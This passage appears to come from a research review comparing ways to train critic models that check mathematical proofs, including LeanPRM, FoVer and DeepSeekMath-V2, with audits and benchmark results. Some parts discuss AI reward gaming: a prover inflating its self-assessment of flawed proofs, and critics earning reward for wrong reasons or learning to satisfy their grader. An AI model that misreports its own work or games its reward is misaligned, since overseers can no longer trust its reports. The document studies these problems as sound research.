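A failed attempt leaves a claim unproved. To refute the claim, someone has to prove its negation, usually by giving a counterexample. Lean's tactic `linarith`, which handles linear arithmetic, fails on both of these claims:

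```lean
example (t : ℝ) : 2 * t ≤ 1 + t ^ 2 := by linarith
example (t : ℝ) : 2 * t ≤ t ^ 2 := by linarith
```

The first claim is true because (t − 1)² is never negative, and Lean accepts a proof that supplies this fact. The second is false at t = 1. The failure of `linarith` does not distinguish them, but this proof does:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ t : ℝ, 2 * t ≤ t ^ 2 := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 1
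  norm_num at h1
```

It assumes that the second claim holds for every t, sets t = 1, and obtains the contradiction 2 ≤ 1.

The form of a claim determines what is needed to refute it. A single counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers, but refuting a claim that some number has a property requires showing that no number has it. To refute an inference, a counterexample must satisfy every assumption available at that point and violate the conclusion. The translation must also be faithful. The claim n² ≥ n is true for every whole number, but if the translator makes n a real number, n = 1/2 refutes the translated version.

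Some bad steps cannot be refuted. In a proof by contradiction, the assumptions cannot all be true, so no example can satisfy them, and every conclusion follows from them even if the reasoning given for it is bad.

On FoVer's logic problems, a rejection normally is a refutation, because Z3 has found a counterexample. Lean offers no such guarantee for general mathematics.

### LeanPRM's error classes and audits

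LeanPRM's second model call repairs a failed proof, discards it, or assigns its first failing step to one of ten classes. Six of these classes are for mathematical errors, and four are for failures of formalization.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the labels with two audits, using Claude Opus 5 as the judge without showing it the labels. In the first audit, the judge read 100 whole proofs from the unfiltered pool and identified the first incorrect step, if any, giving a usable answer for 99. It found an error in only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found none in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Lean's acceptances, combined with the model's check of the prose, produced much better labels than Lean's rejections.

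The second audit covered 30 flagged steps from each of six classes. The judge saw the problem, the flagged step and the steps before it, which it had to assume were correct. It then decided whether the flagged step was both true and adequately justified.

| Class | Meaning | Share of incorrect attempts | Judged sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical** | | | |
| Unjustified assumption | A claim without support from earlier steps | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
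| Invalid inequality bound | A bound in the wrong direction or without justification | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Algebraic identity error | A false or invalid manipulation | | Not audited |
| Bad witness or construction | An object that does not do what the proof needs | | Not audited |
| Modular or divisibility error | Wrong reasoning about remainders or divisors | | Not audited |
| Missing case or side condition | An omitted case or requirement | | Not audited |
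| **Formalization** | | | |
| Automation misuse | A tactic used on a goal it cannot settle | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Other | Any failure outside the other classes | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplication | A lemma used where its stated hypotheses do not hold | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Wrong rewrite direction | An invalid or reversed substitution | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |

The judge rated 77% to 93% of the flagged steps in the formalization classes as sound, so the team removed every proof whose first failure belonged to one of those classes. The removed proofs included the one about 2^d − 1, which had been classed as a theorem misapplication.

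According to the paper, these four classes account for 35.8% of the incorrect attempts, but the shares in its table add up to 34.8%. Rounding could explain at most 0.25 percentage points of the difference. The size of the corpus supports the higher figure. Filtering removed 2,373 proofs, reducing the pool from 13,007 to 10,634. Since 4,264 incorrect proofs remain, there were 6,637 incorrect attempts in total, and filtering removed 35.8% of them. The table is therefore about 60 proofs short. The missing proofs may be "unclassified" attempts, for which the pipeline recorded a failure but no class.

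### The negatives that remain

All 4,264 remaining incorrect proofs have a mathematical error class. But in the two largest of these classes, the judge found 13 of 30 flagged steps (43%) sound. According to the paper, most of these steps are correct, but their Lean code failed for formal reasons and the second model call misclassified them.

With 30 steps, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for this share is 27% to 61%. Pooling the two classes gives 26 of 60, with an interval of 32% to 56%. These classes contain about 2,160 proofs, roughly half of the remaining negatives. At a rate of 43%, about 940 of these proofs would have a sound step marked as the first error, which is 22% of all the remaining negatives even if the four unaudited classes contained no mistakes. If those classes had the same error rate, the total would be about 1,850. The paper lists as a limitation that some borderline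 steps may still carry the wrong label, which seems too mild for error rates this high.

The estimate could still be too high. Claude models wrote the proofs and another Claude model judged them, so the judge may have missed mistakes typical of its own family. When a proof is unfinished, the flagged last step may be a harmless definition, and a judge that sees nothing after it could reasonably call it sound. A proof can also go wrong after a sound flagged step, in which case the overall verdict of "incorrect" is right but the location is wrong.

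Rejections may also be more reliable in the unaudited classes. The tactic `ring` is dependable on ordinary polynomial identities, so its failure on one is strong evidence that the identity is false. One step in a LeanPRM proof states an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. Lean rejected the step, and all four commercial models that the team tested flagged it too. An audit of 30 steps from each of the four unaudited classes would show whether this example is typical.

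### What the noise teaches a critic

If the proof about 2^d − 1 had stayed in the training set, LeanPRM's reward would have encouraged the critic to object to a correctly applied standard fact.

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the critic can predict them from the prose. LeanPRM's training set is balanced, so 50 of every 100 examples are labelled "incorrect". If 43% of those are sound, about 72 of every 100 proofs are sound, and 50 of those 72 have the right label. Accepting a sound proof would still earn a higher reward on average than objecting to it, so wrong labels scattered at random would slow learning more than misdirect it.

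Lean is more likely to reject a valid step when the step cites a lemma with an awkward formal version, compresses several inferences into one sentence, or belongs to a subject that Mathlib covers thinly. Among such proofs, wrong labels may outnumber right ones, and a critic would then score better by objecting even to valid steps. It would learn to predict where Claude's Lean code tends to fail, and it would become too strict with compressed but valid reasoning. Silent repairs, in which Claude fixes a flawed step while translating it into Lean, bias a critic toward leniency, but they affect different proofs, so the two kinds of noise do not cancel out.

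Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report no critic trained on the unfiltered pool alone, so the benefit of removing the formalization classes is unmeasured.

### Four remedies

LeanPRM discards doubtful cases by removing whole classes of flagged steps. Weighted by class size, the audit suggests that about 83% of the removed steps were sound, so the filter also discarded roughly 400 genuine errors. Removing the two noisy mathematical classes as well would remove half of the remaining negatives, most of them genuine errors. A finer filter could put the audit's question to the judge for every flagged step and drop only the steps judged sound. The team did this for 180 steps, but only as an audit. Any error the judge missed would disappear from the training set, and a critic particularly needs such examples.

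A pipeline can also give a step a third label, "unknown". FaithSieve uses "inconclusive" in this way, and Liu and colleagues use "proof not found" in Safe. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) includes a template that marks each step untouched, open, verified or flawed, with a field for a witness to the flaw. The template treats a step as only conditionally established if it relies on a fact that is still open.

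FoVer's loss is a sum over steps, so a similar critic could leave out the unknown steps. This is harder with LeanPRM's reward, because one unknown step also makes the location of the first error uncertain. A third label also loses some good evidence. In an audit of FaithSieve, Wang and colleagues found that its faithfulness filter rejected 10 of 115 faithful statements. Neither FaithSieve nor Safe tests such a label in training a prose critic.

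**Requiring a refutation** before labeling a step wrong would give the most reliable negatives, provided the translation is faithful. FaithSieve already treats a refutation as strong evidence when it judges a proof, but LeanPRM does not require one for a label. With this requirement, the negatives would still include false equations and impossible witnesses, such as choosing n = 1 as a number greater than every N. They would exclude errors inside proofs by contradiction and many unjustified assumptions, since a claim can be true even if the proof gives no reason for it. Unjustified assumptions are LeanPRM's largest class, so the critic would see a much narrower range of mistakes.

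**Repeated repair.** LeanPRM allows only one patch, whereas FaithSieve keeps revising. Once a Lean statement has passed the faithfulness check, FaithSieve normally holds it fixed and revises only the proof, so later repairs can't replace a false claim with a true one. A labelling pipeline could do the same for each flagged step, taking the earlier steps as assumptions and giving a strong prover many attempts. If the prover still failed, that would be better evidence of an error, as in the rise from 56% to 93% above. If it succeeded, that would show only that the claim follows from the earlier steps, and the prover's argument might differ from the one in the prose.

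A pipeline could combine these remedies by trying to prove each flagged claim, then trying to prove its negation, and marking the step unknown if both attempts fail. At FaithSieve's rate of token use per proof, rechecking LeanPRM's 4,264 negatives would take about 530 million tokens. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many of them would remain negative.

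## How well do critics trained on formal verdicts perform?

Critics trained on formal verdicts judge prose better than the same models did before training, and LeanPRM's critic beats one trained on human labels on four of five tests. It still falls well short of the best commercial models on human-graded proofs, and it is unclear how much of its improvement comes from Lean.

### One model, two sets of labels

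Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two critics from Qwen3-4B, one on LeanPRM, their own corpus with Lean labels, and the other on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled solutions to competition problems that they converted to the same label format. The recipe was otherwise identical. Each critic read 32,000 examples over 500 updates, which is about three passes through LeanPRM's training proofs but less than half a pass through PRM800K.

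They compared the critics on five tests. The first, LeanPRM-Bench, contains 200 theorems held out from their own corpus, 100 with a correct proof and 100 with a flawed one. A critic gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly, so a critic that accepts every step scores 50%.

Two tests use hard proofs that people have graded. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the solutions' 1,860 steps. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 expert-graded solutions to 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The LeanPRM team reduced its original four grades to two, "fully correct" and everything else, so a proof with one minor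 slip counts as wrong. They also dropped 13 solutions that were too long for the models.

Both tests measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs the critic accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. A critic that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

In the last two tests, the critic must find the first error in shorter solutions. *ProcessBench* has 3,400 solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level, and its score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. *PRMBench* (2025) contains solutions from PRM800K into which a language model inserted errors. Its usual score would penalize a critic for marking the steps after an error as incorrect, so the LeanPRM team instead counted how often the critic found the first error.

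| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |
| Four commercial models, prompted | 71.7–80.3 | 81.0–86.0 | 80.7–85.4 | 47.1–48.6 | 79.8–84.9 |

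The LeanPRM critic's largest lead, 14.4 points, is on LeanPRM-Bench, but that test comes from the same pipeline as the critic's training data. The same Claude models wrote the proofs in both, and the labels follow the same conventions, so a critic can score higher on the test by learning those conventions.

The stronger models score almost the same on PRMBench. An untrained Qwen3-8B and Claude Opus 5 both score 47.6, and the best commercial score is 48.6. The LeanPRM critic scores 47.4, which is close to the highest score of any model. Training on PRM800K helped little on this test, even though the test's solutions are drawn from PRM800K.

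The exception is ProcessBench, where training on LeanPRM left the score almost unchanged, while training on PRM800K raised it by nearly nine points. PRM800K consists of short solutions like those in ProcessBench, and the LeanPRM team suspects, but has not tested, that a difference in labelling convention explains most of the gap. A high ProcessBench score is also weak evidence that a critic can check harder proofs. Pandit and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, an older critic eighteen times the size of Qwen3-4B, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding first errors in Hard2Verify.

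That leaves Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench as the best evidence. On both, people labelled proofs written by other models, and the LeanPRM critic leads by 9.7 and 9.4 points respectively. But Hard2Verify's graders gave no credit for a step without adequate justification, a standard much like that of LeanPRM's labels. This may favour LeanPRM's critic on Hard2Verify, just as ProcessBench may favour the other critic.

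Each score is an average over three test runs of the same critic, and the LeanPRM critic's scores vary by less than two points. The team trained only one critic on each dataset, so this variation does not include randomness from training. The choice of test proofs adds more uncertainty. With 200 proofs, a score near 75% has a standard error of about three points. A 14-point lead is very unlikely to be chance, but a difference of two or three points on these tests is only weak evidence that one critic is better.

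### Does practice at solving problems help?

To test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics makes a model a better critic regardless of the task, the team trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to solve 19,200 problems with known answers. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it did not become a better critic. It scored 48.3 on LeanPRM-Bench, compared with 48.2 before training, and slightly lower than the untrained model on the other four tests.

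This rules out a general benefit from more mathematics, at least at this scale, but practice with the critic's task could still have helped, since the solver never had to label steps or give a verdict in the required format.

### How much of the gain is format?

Some of the improvement on Hard2Verify probably comes from giving more answers in the required format. The untrained 4B model scored 37.1, while a critic that always gives the same verdict would score 50. The team counted incorrectly formatted answers as wrong, and the most likely reason for the low score is that the model gave many of them.

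Pandit and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without further training, using their own prompt and allowing it 32,000 tokens of output. It scored 77.6 on the same measure, higher than both the untrained 8B model (52.4) and the trained one (66.7) in the LeanPRM experiments. LeanPRM's training limited each response to 6,656 tokens, so it may have partly taught the models to finish within that limit.

Format alone is a poor explanation for the lead over the PRM800K critic, which trained with the same output format and limit. But that critic trained mostly on short solutions, so it may have learned less about finishing its analysis of a long proof.

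The results on IMO-GradingBench are clearer. The untrained 4B model already scored above 50, and training on LeanPRM added 12.6 points, compared with 3.2 for PRM800K.

### Larger and smaller critics

The team repeated the LeanPRM training with models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 22.7 → 54.0 | 48.2 → 74.7 | 45.7 → 75.0 |
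| Hard2Verify | 3.6 → 61.8 | 37.1 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 66.7 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 48.4 → 58.4 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 58.4 → 67.2 |
| PRMBench | 3.5 → 27.7 | 42.5 → 47.4 | 47.6 → 48.0 |
| ProcessBench | 3.2 → 34.9 | 74.3 → 74.9 | 79.5 → 79.3 |

All three models improved on the first three tests, but the smallest model's gains are easy to overrate. Before training, it produced well-formed labels for fewer than one in five proofs on Hard2Verify, PRMBench and ProcessBench. Its final score of 54.0 on LeanPRM-Bench is only four points higher than the score for accepting every proof.

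Doubling the critic's size from 4B to 8B brought almost no benefit. The 8B critic did worse on Hard2Verify, mainly because 9% of its answers were unusable, compared with 2% for the 4B critic. On the usable answers, the two scored 74.7 and 75.1. The 8B model had started ahead on four of the five tests, so training removed most of its advantage. One possible reason is that the corpus contains few distinct mistakes, which limits what a larger model can learn. Wrong labels may also limit both models. Three sizes with one training run each are too few to distinguish these explanations.

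### Choosing among sixteen proofs

A critic with unreliable verdicts can still be useful if it helps someone find a good proof among several attempts. The team tested this on the 30 problems in IMO-GradingBench. For each problem, they drew 16 of the graded proofs, had the critic judge them, and picked one at random from those it accepted. If it accepted none, they picked one at random from all 16.

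The LeanPRM critic's picks were correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K critic and 32.4% for random choice. The 3.5-point gain over chance is about one more correct proof across the 30 problems. The advantage grew as the number of candidates rose to eight, but not beyond.

The PRM800K critic did poorly because it was too lenient. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although people had graded only about 30% as correct. That acceptance rate and its balanced accuracy of 57.0% imply that it accepted about 89% of the correct proofs and about 75% of the flawed ones. Pandit and colleagues found a similar leniency in their tests of 29 models, where the weaker ones failed mainly by accepting nearly every step.

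The LeanPRM critic's small gain is more surprising, given its balanced accuracy of 66.4%. Its T − F is about 0.33, so at least 39% of the proofs it accepted across the whole test were correct. Its picks were correct less often than that, probably because every problem contributes one pick, including problems with few or no correct proofs. A critic can raise its balanced accuracy by accepting more proofs of easy problems and fewer of hard ones, but this does not help it choose between two proofs of the same problem.

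The selection method also cannot rank the proofs that the critic accepts, because the critic gives only a yes or a no. Averaging several verdicts on each proof would give a finer score, but the reported experiment does not include this.

### Commercial models and the 26 disputed proofs

The commercial models in the first table are GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). The team gave them the same instructions as the small critics. On the two human-graded tests, all four scored higher than the LeanPRM critic, by at least 8.2 points on Hard2Verify and 14.3 on IMO-GradingBench. The small critic is far cheaper to run, but someone who wants the most accurate verdict on a difficult proof would do better to use a large model.

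On LeanPRM-Bench the small critic looks more competitive, scoring 74.7 to Sonnet 5's 71.7. A 4B critic with more than three times as much training scored 78.7 on LeanPRM-Bench, 79.0 on Hard2Verify and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench. The team reports it only for reference, because its training included proofs from an earlier procedure and from the unfiltered pool. They also stopped one stage of its training at the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, and 17 proofs from that set later became part of LeanPRM-Bench.

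All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench in their first runs. The longer-trained critic labelled eight of the 26 exactly as Lean did. Over three runs, it matched 29.5% of Lean's labels for these proofs, compared with 11.5% for the PRM800K critic and 7.7% for the untrained model. If Lean's labels are right, a small critic has learned to detect errors that much larger models miss.

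The two examples the team prints do not support such a strong reading. The theorem in the first example states that among 1,985 distinct numbers whose prime factors are all less than 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are less than 26, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of even and odd exponents. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square.

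Step 5 uses induction to show that a set of n such numbers contains at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. Lean rejected the code for this step, so the label places the first error there, but the prose argument is sound. If n is at most 512, the bound requires no pairs. If n is larger, two numbers must share a pattern. Setting them aside leaves n − 2 numbers, which by the induction hypothesis contain at least (n − 514)/2 pairs, and adding the first pair gives (n − 512)/2.

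The gap is in step 6, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product and then counts the roots as if each pair had a different root. The pairs (1, 16) and (2, 8) both have the product 16, so they share the root 4. The Lean code for step 5 also organizes the pairs by their roots, which may be why it failed one step before the gap. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged an error at step 6, so they appear to have found the real gap, but the benchmark marked them wrong. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 missed the gap and accepted the whole proof.

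The second example is the unfinished proof about a sum of quadratics, in which the last step only defines S. The longer-trained critic marked that step incorrect, and every other model accepted all nineteen steps. The label follows LeanPRM's rule for unfinished proofs, which the prompt does not mention. A critic trained on LeanPRM could learn the rule from examples, while the commercial models had to guess it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say the cases they do not print also follow the checker's conventions.

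The longer-trained critic mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled exactly. One of the 12 is the proof with a wrong coefficient in an algebraic identity, and even the PRM800K critic rejected that proof.

Wrong labels also make scores on LeanPRM-Bench harder to interpret. The audit of the training pool implied that between 22% and 43% of the remaining flawed proofs have a sound step marked as the first error. If the same rates hold for the benchmark's 100 flawed proofs, a reader who made no mistakes would score only 78% to 89%. The best commercial score, 80.3%, is already within that range. Further gains could then come from predicting Lean's failures rather than from judging the mathematics better. Mathematicians could find out how many of the benchmark's labels are wrong by relabelling the 100 flawed proofs, starting with the 26.

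### FoVer: from formulas to prose

Because FoVer's critic trains only on formal steps, its scores on prose measure how well that training carries over to ordinary language.

Kamoi and colleagues compared their critics with the same models before training. On ProcessBench, they used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a critic's scores separate correct steps from incorrect ones. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing gives 50%. On the other tests, a model wrote seven solutions to each problem and the critic chose one. The figures for those tests are the percentage of chosen solutions with the right answer.

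| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, separation of steps | 67.4 → 77.3 | 75.9 → 85.8 |
| Best of 7, logic | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Best of 7, mathematics | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| Best of 7, language inference | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Best of 7, general reasoning | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| Best of 7, non-mathematical knowledge | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

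Both models made large gains on ProcessBench, even on problems well beyond the grade-school level of those used in training. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, Llama's score rose from 63.9 to 76.3 and Qwen's from 73.6 to 84.5. These scores are not comparable with LeanPRM's results on the same test because they measure how well a critic ranks steps, and a critic can rank steps well even if it gives them all low scores. LeanPRM's measure requires a definite decision about each solution and penalizes critics that are too strict.

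The trained critics were better at separating correct steps from incorrect ones, but this improved their choices only slightly. The average gains in logic and mathematics were between 1.4 and 2.4 points, and only the two in mathematics were statistically significant. On some individual tests, the trained critic chose worse. For example, Llama's result on MATH fell from 54.4 to 53.6.

The tests furthest from the training data were language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and general reasoning tasks involving schedules, shuffled objects and sorting words. On average, Llama improved significantly on both, but Qwen did not improve significantly on either. In one scheduling problem, a witness saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the solution concluded that she could have visited an art show during those hours. The untrained Llama critic gave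 this step a score of 0.94, and the trained one gave it 0.06.

Llama seems to improve on distant tasks because it learns something general about judging steps. Its score on HANS, a language-inference test, rose from 69.2 to 76.8 when the team trained it only on Isabelle proofs of arithmetic word problems, and to 75.2 when they trained it only on logic. The two kinds of formal data have little content in common with each other or with HANS, but both give practice in rejecting a step that does not follow. A random sample of 10,000 training steps worked about as well as all 40,000.

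A stronger starting model benefited less. The team also trained Qwen3-4B, the model in LeanPRM's main comparison, and its average over five tests rose only from 86.5 to 87.2. Its score on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, fell from 93.2 to 91.6. Newer models may have little left to learn from simple formal exercises, though they might still learn from harder ones.

On the distant tasks, Kamoi and colleagues also tested critics that other groups had trained on human or rollout labels. The FoVer version of Llama had higher averages in language inference and general reasoning than two such critics built on the same model. With Qwen, three of the other groups' critics scored below the untrained model in both areas, while the FoVer version did not. On mathematics and ProcessBench, they compared FoVer only with untrained models, so any decent set of step labels might have produced those gains.

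### The missing control

LeanPRM's comparison with PRM800K has a similar weakness, because the two datasets differ in much more than the source of their labels. LeanPRM contains proofs, mostly of olympiad-style theorems, written by Claude models from 2026. PRM800K contains shorter solutions, written by a version of GPT-4, to problems with final answers. Training a critic on proofs should make it better at judging proofs, even if the labels come from a less reliable source.

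Isolating the value of Lean would require a second critic, trained by the same recipe on LeanPRM's proofs but with different labels. To produce those labels, a strong language model would mark the first error in each proof without seeing any Lean code or compiler output. The experiment would then compare the two critics on human-graded proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run this comparison and cannot say how much of the gain comes from the labels.

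The result is hard to predict. The audit of the unfiltered pool suggests that a model judge's labels would differ from Lean's mainly on the proofs labelled incorrect. Some of these differences would come from subtle errors that Lean caught and the judge missed, which would favour Lean's labels. Others would come from sound steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons, which would favour the judge's labels. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since the judge would read only about 10,000 proofs.

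The control matters because critics can also improve without formal verdicts. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) used no proof assistant and trained critics on proofs that several language models had judged unanimously, with people checking samples. Its 8B critic improved from 71.6% to 76.8% on the paper's own test, and from 70.8% to 75.7% and from 59.3% to 67.5% on two outside sets of human-graded proofs. The largest gain, 8.2 points, is close to the 8.8 points that LeanPRM's 8B critic gained on IMO-GradingBench, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Model-made labels do not always help. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) used them to train a model that checks proposed errors, and found a large gain on Putnam competition problems but none on Hard2Verify.

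### Replication and other subjects

No other group appears to have replicated LeanPRM's results, which date only from October 2026. A replication could start by training several critics on each dataset to see how much the scores vary between training runs.

Program verification would be a natural next subject, because software can already prove that code meets a formal specification. But *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reviews research that mainly uses verifiers to help models write verified code and the annotations the verifier needs. None of that research trains a critic on a program verifier's verdicts and then has it judge prose arguments about code. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose test suites for code and simulators for science as further sources of labels, but they have not tried either. A passing test suite would also be weaker evidence than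 a Lean proof, because it covers only the cases it tests.

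## Can critics be trained as well without a proof assistant?

Critics trained without a proof assistant have the stronger record so far. Several systems that rely on them have reached gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). This is weak evidence about which training labels are better, because the critics trained on a proof assistant's verdicts are much smaller and differ in data and purpose.

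Training on prose alone avoids the translation problem, because the critic reads the proof as its author wrote it and no translator can repair a mistake on the way. Gaps in Mathlib don't matter, and training can cover any criticism that a mathematician would make, including that a true claim lacks a reason. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, also object to the compute that formal proof requires. They cite a formal system that needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for a single Putnam problem, and they expect informal checking to satisfy most practical needs once it is accurate enough. The compute argument has weakened since Armstrong and others began formalizing whole papers in days, but the other points stand.

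### DeepSeekMath-V2, step by step

The most complete published method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians graded a random sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound argument with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

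The critic reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and gives a score on the same scale. Shao and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimization, the method that LeanPRM also uses. If s is the human grade and s′ the critic's score, the reward is

F × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore earns 0.5.

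This reward does not depend on which faults the critic lists. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the experts graded the proof 0. A critic that misses this error, objects to a correct lemma instead and also grades the proof 0 earns the full reward.

Meta-verification is meant to close this loophole. Mathematicians graded a set of the critic's analyses according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades, and multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's score M:

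F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M

On held-out proofs, the average M rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these values of M, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning to write analyses that it scores highly rather than from inventing fewer faults.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) offers a more independent check. Experts wrote an analysis of each of 888 model-written proofs at university level, and a model compared critics' reasons with the experts'. This is easier than judging the reasons unaided, and the model agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The results show that scoring the verdict alone would miss many bad explanations. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but 55.1% when only rejections with acceptable reasons counted.

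### Training the prover and labelling new proofs

Shao and colleagues then used the critic to train a prover. At first the prover's reward was simply the critic's score for its proof. They noticed that the prover, when asked to assess its own work, tended to call it correct even if the critic could easily find errors. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof and changed the reward to

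F × (0.76 × P + 0.24 × A × M)

P is the critic's score for the proof. A is 1 minus the distance between that score and the prover's score for itself, and M is now the meta-verification score of the self-assessment. With the format right, the highest possible rewards are:

| Critic's score for the proof | Prover's score for itself | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
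| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The formula rewards a prover for admitting an error only if the critic also finds the error. The first column contains the critic's judgment, which may be wrong. If the critic misses a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a prover that admits the error and scores itself 0 gets 0.76, while one that claims a perfect proof can get 1.

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the critic needs new labels. Human grading was too slow, so Shao and colleagues replaced it with more computation:

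1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier reads each analysis that reports a fault m times, and the analysis stands if most readings confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. The pipeline discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

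The last two rounds of training used only these automatic labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give an agreement rate.

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs, writes 64 analyses of each, and revises the best ones. It stops after 16 rounds or when one proof passes all 64 analyses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a search can cost $3,000 per problem. Experts graded the model's proofs. It solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025, and four problems plus part of a fifth from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that labels made without Lean can train a very strong system. But they don't show how often the critic accepts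 bad proofs, because they measure the prover, the critic and the search together.

### Where such systems stand in late 2026

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a prose-only system entered in IMO 2026. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. The system combines three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters. During the search, it accepts a proof only if two of these versions each read it eight times and give it full marks every time. The training largely follows DeepSeek's reward but drops the self-assessment term, which is evidently not essential. *MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) describes a similar system built on the MiniMax-M3 model, with a critic designed to accept few flawed proofs. The system scored 35 out of 42 on IMO 2025 and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

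University mathematics is harder for critics. In Kong and colleagues' tests from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. Newer models have appeared since, and the test is harder than a random sample would be, because the team kept proofs on which one model's repeated verdicts disagreed. They also trained a critic of their own, starting from a model with 35 billion parameters, and measured the effect of each addition on 94 held-out proofs:

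| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Rewarded for the reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert labels | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With eight readings, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The 4.8-point gain from rewarding reasons is weak evidence on so few proofs. The repaired proofs made a larger difference. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, which had made the critic too strict, so the team had models fix about 1,200 of them using the experts' suggestions. Unlike a silent repair in Lean, these fixes change the text the critic reads, so the label "correct" matches that text, provided the models that checked the repairs were right.

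The final critic beat GPT-5.5, which accepted 63.2% of the valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones, but the critic's training still depended on about 2,000 expert annotations.

### Pessimistic verification

The last row of the table uses pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any one of several readings finds an error. Suppose a single reading catches a given flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time. If the readings are independent, eight of them will catch the flaw 94% of the time but will also reject 15% of sound proofs. A majority vote would catch the flaw only 6% of the time, because at least five of the eight readings would have to find it. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting barely changed a critic's accuracy.

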